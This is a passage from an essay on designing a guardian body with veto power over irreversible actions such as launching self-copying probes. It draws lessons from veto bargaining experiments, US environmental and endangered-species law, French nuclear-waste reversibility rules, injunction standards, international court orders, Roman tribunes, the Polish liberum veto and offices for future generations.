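| Outcomes that gave the veto player at least two-thirds | 43% | 36% |
| Chance of leaving such a division in the next round | 3% | 2% |
| Outcomes that gave everyone at least a quarter | 15% | 23% |
| Chance that such a division survived the next round | 55% | 80% |

The veto player's average share rose over time, and faster in the less patient committees, as Nunnari had predicted. Once a veto player had most of the money, the others almost never got it back. The main departure from the theory was that roughly equal divisions survived when they should have broken up immediately. Games lasted between one and 13 rounds, too few to show where the drift towards the veto player would have ended. Every veto player could also make proposals, so the reassuring theorem about those who cannot has still not been tested experimentally.

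### How well the games fit a guardian

These laboratory results are a poor guide to how often a guardian would abuse its position, because the students were dividing money they could take home and a guardian is supposed to have no stake in the outcome. The single-scale model fits better because it requires only that the guardian have an opinion. A panel of unpaid judges who sincerely thought 3 was the right amount of settlement would still move the result from 10 to 6.

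The guardian would also have a stake in its own authority. If the outcome of each dispute over its powers became the starting point for the next, and changes needed its consent, it could accept every extension and refuse every cut, so Nunnari's ratchet would apply to its mandate too. The simplest protection is to give the guardian no vote on changes to its mandate.

Judges who truly had no stake would be more like a jury whose members pool what they know. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016), majority rule with veto power did better at this task than requiring unanimity. This is a reason not to require the guardian's judges to be unanimous, but it isn't evidence that a veto improves on ordinary majority voting.

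*Policy Experimentation in Committees* models a committee that chooses in each period between a risky reform and a safe alternative. Without veto players, the committee can experiment as much as it should even if members can redistribute only small amounts among themselves, but it needs to be able to redistribute more when some members hold vetoes. A guardian might therefore block a worthwhile trial that its members stood to lose from unless somebody compensated them, and the compensation would look very much like a bribe.

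### Rules that would reduce the leverage

The most important safeguard is a ban on conditional approvals. A guardian that tells a company it will clear a launch only with half as many probes is making its own proposal. If it could insist on its terms, it would get 3 in the example instead of 6. Nunnari's results suggest the ban has to be complete, because a veto player who proposes only occasionally still gains over time.

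Judges could get around the ban by hinting. If they write that the probes would have passed had they obeyed a recall signal, they come close to setting a condition. But a company that isn't told why its plan failed has to guess, and may fail again. The mandate could let judges state which part of the definition a plan met, such as the cost of reversal, without letting them design the replacement.

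Published reasons would also reduce how much the guardian can gain from the company's uncertainty. A company that puts the chance of a strict guardian at 70 per cent proposes only 2, but it would propose 6 if earlier rulings made clear that the guardian accepts anything up to 6. A guardian that has to justify each veto under the definition would also find it harder to reject an acceptable plan just to look tough.

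A ban on private negotiation before a ruling would remove the chance to threaten a veto. But Cameron and McCarty show that Congress is better off hearing threats when they carry real information, so open hearings may be a better rule than silence. In the experiments that *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* surveys, members of majority-rule committees talked mostly in private, and proposers used the talks to find the members whose votes they could win with the smallest shares. When every member had a veto, discussion was mostly public and about fairness, and it led to faster agreement and more equal divisions.

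The guardian would be weaker if a legislature could overrule it. For example, if the legislature's decisive member preferred 4, the company could propose 8 and succeed.

Paying members a fixed salary and barring them from owning shares in the companies they judge would deal with their financial interests but not their opinions. With the default at 0, the result moves two points for each point the members' ideal moves, until the result reaches the company's ideal. Replacing members who prefer 3 with members who prefer 1 would lower the result from 6 to 2, so whoever appoints the members has a large influence on what the company can build.

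## How statutes and courts test for irreversible harm

The National Environmental Policy Act has required American officials since 1970 to say which of their actions are irreversible. Some laws only require officials to disclose an irreversible step before they take it. Others forbid the step, usually for a limited time, which is much closer to a guardian's veto.

The best-known international clauses on irreversible harm remove one excuse for delaying protective measures, but they don't give anyone the power to stop a project. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a government facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein quotes a similar clause from the UN climate convention of the same year, which adds that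 climate policies should bring global benefits at the lowest possible cost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists questions that such wording raises, including what "serious or irreversible damage" means and how plausible a threat has to be. The "or" also lets a government avoid the question of reversibility by calling the damage serious.

### Duties to disclose

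The National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to prepare an environmental impact statement for a project with significant effects. The statement must describe, among other things, the "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources that the project would involve. The agency may then go ahead with the project, because the Act regulates only how agencies decide.

Agencies read the phrase broadly. The Bureau of Land Management's *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources* applies it to decisions that limit future generations' use of a resource, and gives the example of a gravel pit, because gravel is not renewable. By that standard, almost any mine or building qualifies. In New York City's *Bronx Special Natural Area District Update EIS*, a review of new zoning rules, officials declared an irreversible commitment of potential development sites, although the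 plan identified no particular sites. Officials who only have to list irreversible effects lose nothing by listing too many, but an authority that used the same standard to block actions would block every gravel pit.

The clause has had more effect on timing. Courts have held that the study must come before the commitment, so they have had to decide when an agency commits itself. A leading case is *Conner v. Burford* (1988), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It concerned more than 700 oil and gas leases that the government had sold in two Montana forests without an impact statement. Some leases barred companies from using the surface without further approval. The rest let the government attach conditions to drilling but not refuse it. The court required the study before the sale only for leases that left the government unable to refuse. The federal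 appeals court in Washington, D.C., had taken the same approach in 1983. According to the National Academies, it held that an agency could postpone the study until after the sale only if the agency kept complete power to prevent disturbance of the surface.

Under this test, a commitment is irreversible once the government has lost the power to refuse, even if no ground has been disturbed. A duty to publish a study can then stop a project in practice. Earthjustice's *Oil/Gas Leases Abandoned in Montana's Flathead River Valley* describes leases from 1982, apparently some of those in *Conner*. A judge put them on hold in 1988, and nobody ever developed them. Conoco eventually gave up 169,000 acres of the leases, though Montana's senators had also asked it to.

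The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) placed the moment of commitment earlier. The Makah, a tribe in Washington state, wanted to resume hunting gray whales after seventy years. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration signed a contract promising to ask the International Whaling Commission for a quota. In October 1997, one day before the Commission met, the agency issued its final environmental assessment, a shorter study that found no significant impact. Two of the three judges held that the contract was an irreversible commitment, so the assessment came too late. They thought it highly likely that the promise had slanted the assessment in favour of the hunt.

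Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, though he called the question close. In his view, nothing was irretrievable while the tribe still needed official approval to hunt whales, and a study done before that point would be premature. The Commission might have refused the quota, the agency still had to issue regulations, and no court could have forced the government to keep its promise.

The majority used "irreversible" to describe the government's loss of freedom to decide, which is odd because the government could have broken the contract. Neither opinion depended on whether killing whales is irreversible. The gray whale population had recovered, and the tribe wanted only about four whales a year.

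A guardian would face the same choice about when to step in. Suppose a company orders a fleet of self-copying probes ten years before the launch. A guardian that followed the majority would act when the company signed the contracts, and one that followed Kleinfeld would wait for the launch. Kleinfeld's test is easier to apply and keeps the mandate narrower. But after ten years of spending, the company would fight a veto much harder, and the people judging the launch might be reluctant to waste so much money. The majority cited an earlier case in which the Forest Service wanted to build a logging road before studying the timber sales. That court required the study first because a finished road would have biased the decision towards logging.

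*Metcalf* delayed the hunt but did not forbid it. The tribe had already killed one whale, in May 1999. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the same court later ruled against a new quota because the government had again failed to prepare an impact statement. In 2024 the agency approved a hunt of up to 25 whales over ten years, subject to a further permit.

#### How Congress and the Supreme Court narrowed the duty

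In 2023 Congress inserted the word "Federal" before "resources" in the commitments clause. Agencies now have to list only commitments of federal resources, so privately owned woodland destroyed by a federally licensed pipeline may no longer count. The *Metcalf* majority also relied on regulations on the timing of studies, which the White House removed in 2025 along with its rules on cumulative effects. Judges who want to keep the timing rule will have to base it on the Act itself or on each agency's own procedures.

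The Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision of May 2025 limited how far agencies must look beyond the project under review. It also weakened the remedy for a faulty environmental study. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the Court recognised that a judge who sends a faulty study back does not always have to suspend the project's approval in the meantime. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead even after a court has found an error. For an irreversible project, this removes most of the benefit of winning in court, because a company could fell a forest while the agency was still rewriting its study.

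### A statute that freezes commitments

Section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act is the closest thing in American law to the guardian's mandate. A federal agency whose project may affect a protected species must consult one of the government's two wildlife services. Once consultation begins, the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* bars the agency and any company seeking its permission from making an "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out reasonable alternatives complying with the Act. Consultation should take 90 days unless the parties agree to extend it. The ban can last longer than the consultation, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources* keeps it in force until the agency has met its duty not to jeopardize the species.

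Congress added section 7(d) in 1978, after the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, the snail darter. *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas*, a 1996 decision by the federal district court in Idaho, recounts this history. The government had spent $78 million on the dam, and a trial judge had refused to stop it partly because about $53 million would be lost. Congress wanted to prevent agencies from spending so much on a project that cancelling it would seem absurd. In an early decision, a court therefore asked whether an investment was salvageable, meaning that the agency could still use it for a different version of the project or for another project.

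The section has several features of a minimal guardian. It only blocks commitments, only for a limited time, and only if they are both irreversible and likely to close off a better alternative. But no special body enforces it; environmental groups sue, and judges decide. The wildlife service also has some power to make proposals, which a minimal guardian would lack, because it must suggest alternatives if it finds that a project would jeopardize a species.

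The Idaho court reviewed how other judges had applied the section before it ruled on cattle grazing at Elk Creek, where threatened salmon spawn.

| Activity during consultation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selling timber from federal land (Ninth Circuit) | Blocked | Timber sales always count as irreversible |
| Grazing cattle (federal court in Oregon) | Allowed | The agency can move, fence or herd the cattle at any time |
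| Removing fallen timber (same court) | Allowed | The agency can change when and how crews remove it |
| Grazing cattle at Elk Creek (Idaho) | Blocked | The agency may not clear its own plan without the wildlife service |
| Building a sewage tunnel (federal court in Massachusetts) | Allowed | The tunnel would also fit other ways of discharging the sewage |
| Selling offshore oil leases north of Alaska (appeals court in Washington, D.C.) | Allowed | The early work closes off no alternatives |

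Most of these results make sense. Judges asked whether the agency could still change course, and for timber sales they turned the answer into a fixed rule. In this way, courts gradually turn a general standard into a list of forbidden acts. The two grazing rulings conflict, however, even though the same environmental group brought both cases and the Oregon decision was less than a year old when the other was issued.

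The Oregon judge also noticed a circularity in the section. To know whether a commitment forecloses reasonable alternatives, a court needs to know what the alternatives are, but the wildlife service identifies them only at the end of the consultation. A guardian would have this problem on a much larger scale, because it would have to protect whatever options humanity might choose after centuries of reflection without knowing what they were. The safest response is to assume that any option might matter, but then the alternatives test would barely limit the guardian.

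Courts also disagree about how much of a project to examine at once. In *Conner* the Ninth Circuit required the wildlife service to study the whole project, from lease sale to oil production, before the sale, because separate studies might allow drilling to destroy the habitat piece by piece. The Washington court let officials study the Alaskan leases stage by stage, because the law on offshore oil divides such projects into stages with a new decision at each. The Ninth Circuit has also treated an offshore sale more leniently than sales on land. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Village of False Pass v. Clark* records the court's view that one such sale was not an irreversible commitment.

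#### The exemption

A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the God Squad, can exempt a project from the Act's protections even if the project will drive a species to extinction. Congress created the committee in the same year as section 7(d). After the committee refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, Congress exempted it through a special law in 1979, and the government finished the dam.

On 31 March 2026 the committee exempted all oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth requested the exemption because lawsuits over endangered species kept energy companies from planning, which he considered a threat to national security. The Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf, and about 50 remain. Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil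 And Gas Operations* (2026) notes that this was the committee's first exemption on security grounds. The Texas Observer's *How Trump’s ‘God Squad’ Could Devastate Endangered Species Along Texas’ Gulf Coast* (2026) reports that the proceedings lasted 17 minutes and quotes an Earthjustice lawyer who expects the exemption to produce no additional oil.

In June a federal court dismissed a challenge to the government's latest study of how the drilling affects endangered species. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026), the court held that the exemption had left nothing to decide, although lawsuits against the exemption itself were pending.

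The main American law against extinction let six committee members decide in less than twenty minutes to risk the loss of a species. A guardian's mandate would need some way to allow urgent actions, but the Act lets a single official remove the protection, because the committee must grant an exemption whenever the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security.

### A law that requires reversibility

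Section 7(d) treats irreversibility as a yes-or-no question, while French law on nuclear waste treats it as a matter of degree that changes over the life of a project. A law of July 2016 governs Cigéo, a planned repository about 500 metres under eastern France for the country's most dangerous waste. The law defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reconsider earlier choices and change the plan.

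The operator must therefore build gradually, keep the design adaptable and remain able to recover waste already underground. A 2006 law had set a minimum of 100 years for this. The operator must also review the repository's reversibility with the public at least every five years, and only Parliament can authorise the final closure. Of the four values that a definition of irreversibility needs, French law gives the actor (later generations), a minimum time and an indication of the degree (recovery of the waste packages), but no limit on the cost.

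In 2011, the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, published a six-level scale that shows how recovery becomes harder.

| Level | Where the waste is | What recovery would involve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In storage | Lifting the packages out |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell underground | Reversing the steps that put them there |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Removing the seal first |
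| 4 | In a sealed section of the repository | Digging out the access tunnels |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Sinking new shafts from the surface |
| 6 | In packages that have decayed | Mining contaminated material |

Recovery remains possible in principle at every level, so the scale has no single point at which disposal becomes irreversible. Waste is easiest to recover at the first levels, but people have to guard and maintain the site, whereas a closed repository stays safe even if everyone forgets about it. If society collapsed, waste that later generations could easily recover would be more dangerous than waste that was harder to reach.

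A guardian could use a scale like this to judge a project in stages and intervene only when the project is about to move from, say, level 4 to level 5. The French law similarly reserves the last step for Parliament. That law has the advantage of covering one kind of object, and engineers can plan how to recover it and estimate the cost. Nobody has a comparable scale for changes to human biology or the founding of a world government.

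### Standstill orders

Courts can also block an action temporarily when no statute mentions irreversibility. A preliminary injunction is an order that stops someone from acting until the court has decided the case. The judge does not yet know who is right, so the plaintiff usually has to show a risk of irreparable harm, which means harm that neither money nor a later judgment could remedy. Irreparable harm is narrower than irreversible change. Bulldozing a garage is irreversible, for example, but the harm is not irreparable if the owner can use compensation to replace it.

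In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner expressed the balance as a formula. A judge should grant the injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Here P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting.

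In the Elk Creek dispute, for example, the ranch manager said that keeping 738 cattle off the land would cost about $225,000, because he would have to sell them in a poor market. If Hd is $225,000, an injunction is justified only if the harm to the salmon exceeds the following amounts.

| Chance that the environmental groups are right | Harm needed to justify an injunction |
|---|---|
| 10% | $2,025,000 |
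| 25% | $675,000 |
| 50% | $225,000 |
| 90% | $25,000 |

The judge did no such calculation and did not have to put a monetary value on the salmon. He explained that in cases under the Endangered Species Act, Congress had taken away the courts' usual discretion to weigh the parties' interests, because it had already decided the balance in favour of the species.

The formula would be dangerous if used by a guardian that thought the whole future was at stake. If the possible harm were a thousand times as great as the harm from delay, the formula would require the guardian to freeze an action whenever the chance that the objectors were right exceeded about 0.1 per cent, and almost any new technology would meet that condition.

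In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar training off southern California because the sound can injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show both that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible, and that they are likely to win the case. It then decided that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the whales, even if that harm was irreparable. Appeals courts still disagree about whether a weaker case can succeed when the threatened harm is very serious, but the harm must still be likely.

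The four-part definition of an irreversible action omits probability, which courts have repeatedly had to add. The Massachusetts judge who allowed the sewage tunnel refused to halt construction over "concerns" about endangered species without a likelihood of harm, and noted that stopping work would prolong the pollution of coastal waters. Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act Updates* (2026) describes a March 2026 ruling in which a court in California struck down a government rule that counted only effects "reasonably certain to occur", because the rule let officials ignore harms that were uncertain but had scientific support. The drafters of a guardian's mandate would have to choose a minimum probability as well as the actor, time, cost and degree.

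#### Which state of affairs is the status quo?

Judges often say that a standstill order preserves the status quo, but the parties may disagree about what the status quo is. At Elk Creek, the Forest Service argued that it was grazing, since cattle had used the pastures in earlier summers. The judge thought this defied common sense and said that, given the Act's protective purpose, the status quo was the absence of grazing.

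Many courts instead look for the last state of affairs that nobody contested. By that standard, the Forest Service had a fair argument. The judge could also rely on his own order from seven months earlier, which had banned grazing there. He described the status quo as maintaining that ban, so one temporary freeze became the starting point for the next decision.

Research on penalties for artificial agents met the same difficulty in choosing a starting point for comparison, and a guardian could exploit it. If an industry has been growing by 10 per cent a year, the status quo might be its present size or its present growth rate, and a guardian free to choose could block either the next factory or any attempt to slow the industry down. The guardian's own vetoes could also become the status quo, so that people who wanted to resume an activity would have to prove it was safe. A mandate could reduce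 this risk by fixing a date for the comparison and stating that a lapsed veto has no effect on later cases.

### International orders

The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, can order provisional measures to protect the parties' rights until it gives judgment. It requires a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to those rights. It must also appear to have jurisdiction, and the rights must be at least plausible.

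For decades states disagreed about whether such orders were binding. In March 1999 the Court told the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen on death row in Arizona. Arizona executed him the same day. In its *LaGrand* judgment of 2001, the Court held that its provisional measures are binding and that the United States had violated the 1999 order.

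Since then, states have obeyed some of these orders and ignored others. Cambodia and Thailand withdrew soldiers from the area around the temple of Preah Vihear in 2012, a year after the Court told them to. Pakistan did not execute Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian it had convicted of spying, while his case was before the Court. But Texas executed the Mexican citizen José Medellín in August 2008, less than three weeks after an order meant to prevent it. In March 2022 the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia continued them. The Court has also found, years later, that Uganda, Serbia and Nicaragua had each violated its orders. Constanze Schulte's 2004 study of compliance with the Court's decisions found a weaker record for provisional measures than for final judgments.

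The Court has no police of its own, and Russia can veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to enforce an order against it. These cases are too few and too different to show when states comply. But they suggest that a legally binding order would not be enough for a guardian to stop a powerful state determined to act.

A failed request can still affect the final outcome. In 2006 Argentina asked the Court to stop Uruguay from building two pulp mills on their shared river. The Court refused because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat of irreparable damage, and it noted that Uruguay was building at its own risk. One of the mills was running by the time the Court gave judgment in 2010. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult Argentina but did not order it to dismantle the mill. Section 7(d) exists to prevent this situation, in which money already spent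 influences the decision.

#### Advisory Opinion 32/25

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further than any of these bodies in *Advisory Opinion 32/25*, which it adopted in May 2025 and published that July. Chile and Colombia had asked it what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. A narrow majority of the judges recognised a prohibition on human conduct that may irreversibly affect the interdependence and vital balance of the common ecosystem on which the life of species depends. They gave it the status of *jus cogens*, a small class of rules, including the bans on genocide and slavery, that states may not set aside even by treaty.

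The prohibition covers only irreversible damage to the balance of the ecosystem that all species share, so the loss of one frog species to a dam would probably fall outside it. The word "may" extends it to risks as well as certain harm, but the rule specifies no period, cost or probability. Until later cases supply them, a state cannot tell from the rule whether its coal plants violate it.

The opinion is advisory, and the Inter-American Court cannot use it to halt a project anywhere. Later the same month, the International Court of Justice did not adopt the claim about *jus cogens* in its own advisory opinion on climate change. For now, the Inter-American Court's rule is better evidence that some judges would accept a worldwide ban on certain irreversible acts than that such a ban exists.

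### Facts, precedent and appeal

Judges have worked with "irreversible" and "irreparable" for decades without agreeing on a definition. This is good evidence that people can apply a vague mandate case by case, but the judges had a great deal of help. The studies of the Makah hunt ran to 200 pages, and the judge in the Elk Creek case toured the pastures with both sides' lawyers the day before the hearing. He also had earlier rulings holding that timber sales were irreversible and that a reusable tunnel was not. An appeals court could have corrected a mistake, and Congress could have changed the Act if it disliked the result.

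A guardian ruling on the first self-copying probes would have no earlier launches to study and no similar decisions to follow. Its early rulings would be less predictable than a court's and would concern the largest and least familiar risks. It might do better to start with smaller cases, such as test flights near Earth, so that companies could learn how it interprets its mandate before much depended on a ruling.

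Courts can be wrong about irreversibility. In the Tellico Dam case, they accepted that the dam would probably wipe out the snail darter. Biologists later found the fish in other streams, and the government took it off the list of protected species in 2022. In 2025, researchers reported that it had never been a separate species. A judge can lift an injunction when circumstances change, and a guardian's mandate would likewise have to let people reopen a veto.

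## Offices that could only block: tribunes, the liberum veto and later cases

A court can block a project only when somebody brings a case. Some states have instead given officials a standing veto, and a few of these offices lasted long enough to show how such a power can develop. None matches the minimal guardian exactly, because their holders could also propose laws or give advice.

### The tribunes of Rome

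According to Roman tradition, the plebeians, the citizens outside a small group of patrician families, walked out of the city in 494 BC to protest their debts. To bring them back, the Senate let them elect their own officers, the tribunes of the plebs, to protect them. There were only a few tribunes at first and later ten, each serving for a year. The surviving accounts were written centuries later, so the early details are uncertain.

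A tribune could step between a citizen and an official who was about to punish him. Any one tribune could also use the power of intercession to veto an official's act, a bill, an election or a decree of the Senate. He had to be there in person, and his power stopped about a mile outside Rome. He commanded no soldiers, but his person was inviolable. The plebeians had sworn to treat anyone who harmed a tribune as accursed, and such a person could lose his property and his life.

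The tribunes gained further powers because they organised their own elections. They called and presided over the plebeian assembly that elected them, and once it had met, they could put other questions to it. In 471 BC the tribune Volero Publilius secured a law that moved the elections to an assembly where patricians had less influence, which made the office more independent. The assembly's resolutions at first bound only plebeians, but from 287 BC they bound every citizen. Tribunes thus came to propose much of Rome's legislation, and they later also gained the right to summon the Senate.

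The tribunes also used the veto to help pass laws. The historian Livy writes that in the 370s BC the patricians persuaded some tribunes to veto bills proposed by two of their colleagues, Licinius and Sextius. The two men retaliated by vetoing the election of Rome's senior magistrates for five years, though modern historians doubt that the city went so long without them. The bills passed in 367 BC, including one that opened the consulship, the highest regular office, to plebeians. If the story is broadly true, two men who could formally only block the elections were able to demand concessions in return for allowing them.

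Senators who wanted to stop a tribune usually looked for another tribune to veto him, since any one of the ten could veto the other nine. In an emergency the state could also appoint a dictator, whom the tribunes originally could not veto.

#### Octavius, Sulla and Augustus

In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to take public land from people who held more than the legal limit and give it to the poor. His fellow tribune Marcus Octavius vetoed the bill. Plutarch, who wrote more than two centuries later, says that Octavius held much public land himself and that Gracchus offered to cover his losses. When Octavius refused, Gracchus vetoed other public business and then asked the assembly to remove him. The assembly voted by tribe, and 18 of the 35 tribes made a majority. After 17 had voted for removal, Gracchus stopped the count and begged Octavius to give way. Octavius refused again,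 the next tribe's vote removed him from office, and the land bill passed.

Gracchus argued that a tribune who worked against the people had forfeited the office. On that argument, a tribune could keep his veto only while he agreed with the majority, who did not need it. In 67 BC another tribune tried to veto a huge military command for the general Pompey. The bill's sponsor followed Gracchus's precedent and called a vote to remove him, and the tribune withdrew his veto after 17 tribes had voted. Tribunes were also supposed to be inviolable, but when Gracchus stood for a second term, a crowd led by senators beat him to death.

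Sulla, who seized Rome in a civil war, tried to make the tribunate harmless in 81 BC. He restricted the tribunes' power to propose laws, limited their veto (ancient writers disagree about how far) and barred former tribunes from every higher office, so that ambitious men would avoid the post. Soon after his death, a law of 75 BC lifted the bar on higher office, and in 70 BC the consuls Pompey and Crassus restored the remaining powers. Both men had something to gain, since tribunes could get popular laws passed for a general whom the Senate distrusted.

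Augustus was a patrician and could not be a tribune, so in 23 BC he received the powers of a tribune for life without holding the office. He could veto any official, summon the Senate and propose laws, and nobody could lawfully harm him. Rome still elected ten tribunes a year, but they could do little to check him because he also controlled the legions. He ruled because of his armies more than his veto. The tribunician power gave his rule a civilian and popular form, and later emperors counted the years of their reigns by it.

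### The liberum veto

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth had an elected king and a parliament, the Sejm, whose deputies represented local assemblies of nobles. The nobles regarded one another as equals, so they thought a majority had no right to overrule even one district. From the mid-seventeenth century, this principle allowed a single deputy to end a session and void everything agreed during it. This power is known as the liberum veto, Latin for "free veto".

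The unanimity principle had done much less damage before. Czapliński (1970), in *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research*, found that the Sejm often passed resolutions although some deputies disagreed. If opponents would not give way, the chamber usually dropped the disputed item and went on to the next. In 1611 the deputies crossed out or tore up the bills that drew objections, and 140 others became law.

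In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Upytė in Lithuania, objected to extending the Sejm's session beyond its time limit. The other deputies accepted that one objection was enough, and the session ended without passing any laws. In 1669 a deputy ended a session before its time had run out, and in 1688 a session collapsed before the deputies had elected a speaker. In 1698 a veto also ended the Sejm that the new king Augustus II had called to reconcile his opponents. The Polish article *Seym ten bez początku zaczął się, bez końca kończy się* (roughly, "This Sejm began without a beginning and ends without an end") is about that session.

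| Period | Sessions | Sessions that passed no laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1572–1652 | 69 | 11 (16%) |
| Sigismund III alone, 1587–1632 | 37 | 5 (14%) |
| John III Sobieski, 1674–1696 | | About half |
| Augustus II, 1697–1733 | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| Augustus III, 1735–1762 | 14 | 13 (93%) |

The figures up to 1652 come from Czapliński, and those for Augustus III come from the sessions described in Perłakowski's *Between Liberty and Crisis* (2021). Between 1573 and 1763, 53 sessions passed no laws, and the historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of these failures to a formal veto. Other sessions ran out of time, sometimes because deputies obstructed them. In 1746, the opposition dragged out the debates until the last day and then objected to continuing by candlelight.

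Deputies sometimes broke up sessions for petty reasons. One did so in 1702 because the king had passed him over for a court office. In 1754 the powerful Czartoryski family ended a session that might have taken away their share of a large estate that had been divided. The last session of Augustus III's reign, in 1762, collapsed in a quarrel over whether a minister's son was a noble. Stanisław Poniatowski, the deputy who broke it up, became king two years later and had to govern with the Sejm himself.

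#### Foreign governments

A veto that any deputy could use also suited the Commonwealth's neighbours. Russian and Prussian envoys helped wreck the session of 1719–20 by winning over army commanders who resented limits on their powers. Russia was also behind the failures of 1720 and 1722. Between 1729 and 1732 Russia, Prussia and France worked to break up sessions, although France and Russia wanted different men as the next king. In 1732 the Russian envoy had instructions to organise a revolt in Lithuania against the king if he could not stop the Sejm.

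Perłakowski's evidence is strongest on what the envoys wanted and whom they worked with. Historians agree that foreign governments bribed deputies, but it is harder to tell whether the money changed a deputy's mind or rewarded him for doing what his patron had already decided. In 1726 the Prussian and Russian envoys tried to break up the Sejm but failed to cooperate, and it finished its work and passed a reform of the courts. One session proves little, but it suggests that foreign interference sometimes determined whether a Sejm was broken up.

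#### Escape by confederation

Polish nobles could lawfully avoid the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league with a stated purpose, because a Sejm that met under a confederation's rules decided by majority. The country was under a confederation for almost 15 years between 1702 and 1717. The period ended with the "Silent Sejm" of 1 February 1717, which met for a single day to approve a settlement that the king and his noble opponents had already negotiated. The settlement created a permanent budget for the army. According to a familiar story, the Russian ambassador surrounded the building with soldiers and forbade anyone to speak. Perłakowski rejects this story and says that the negotiators had shut the ambassador out of their final talks.

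Between sessions, the king could consult councils of senators, which voted by majority and dealt with the army, finance and diplomacy. They kept the government running while the Sejm was paralysed, but their decisions needed the Sejm's approval.

The Sejm introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters in the 1760s. In 1768, under Russian pressure, it adopted a set of "cardinal laws" that protected the liberum veto in other matters. A confederated Sejm abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791. But the country's enemies could also use confederation. In 1793 another confederated Sejm, meeting at Grodno under Russian and Prussian duress, approved the loss of much of the country's territory. Two years later the neighbours divided up what remained.

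#### Cause or symptom?

Many historians regard the veto as a major cause of the Commonwealth's collapse. Perłakowski thinks this view owes too much to Władysław Konopczyński, whose history of the liberum veto appeared in French in 1930 and shaped how Western scholars saw the Sejm. Perłakowski points instead to rival noble families and to Russia, which opposed any reform that would have strengthened the country. Russia could get what it wanted without the veto, as it did in 1733 when it sent an army of 60,000 to put Augustus III on the throne. On this view, deputies broke up sessions because the state was already weak and divided.

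Czapliński adds that unanimity had a sensible purpose. Polish kings could hand out estates and honours, and he thinks they could almost always have bought a majority, as Robert Walpole did in the British Parliament. Requiring unanimity made the Sejm hard for a king to control, because he could not so easily buy everyone, but it also made the Sejm easy for anybody else to stop.

The record before 1652 partly supports these historians, because the Sejm worked reasonably well for 80 years while its members believed in unanimity. But an objection in that period usually blocked only one bill, whereas later it destroyed a whole session. Russia also protected the veto in 1768, which it would have had little reason to do if the veto made no difference. The veto probably resulted from political division and also kept the Commonwealth from recovering.

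### Offices for people not yet born

Since the 1990s, several parliaments and governments have created offices to represent future generations, whose interests a long reflection would also have to protect. *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose 2024) compares eight formally independent ones. Four of them no longer exist, including the two with the greatest powers.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner could examine any bill and appear before the committee considering it. Committees had to allow time for this, so in practice the commissioner could delay a bill but never defeat it. The office had four employees. Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations, who started work in 2008, had 34, most of them lawyers. The ombudsman dealt mainly with the environment, and could go to court and seek the suspension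 of official decisions that threatened serious damage. Of the eight offices, only these two had a suspensive veto or a legal right of action, and neither office still exists.

Rose compares the two offices' formal powers but does not count how often either delayed anything. Even a count would miss the bills that ministers changed in advance to avoid a delay, and in the standard bargaining model most of a veto's influence comes from these changes.

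Both offices ended soon after a change of government. The Knesset left its commissioner's post empty when the first term ended in 2006, after disputes over the budget and the commissioner's influence on its work. The office formally existed for a few more years. In Hungary, the ombudsman's link to the old constitution did not protect the office, because a right-wing government had a large enough majority to rewrite the constitution. In 2012 it replaced the ombudsman with a deputy to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The deputy has fewer powers and needs the Commissioner's support for staff and money.

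#### Too strong or too weak

Rose finds that countries sometimes create strong offices of this kind, although the philosophers Michael Kates and Karsten Klint Jensen had doubted that such offices could ever be strong. They asked why voters and politicians who care too little about the future would create a body that forces them to care more. Israel and Hungary created the two strongest offices when growth was below average and unemployment above it, which should have made politicians reluctant to think about the long term. In Israel, one member of parliament's idea was enough to start the process.

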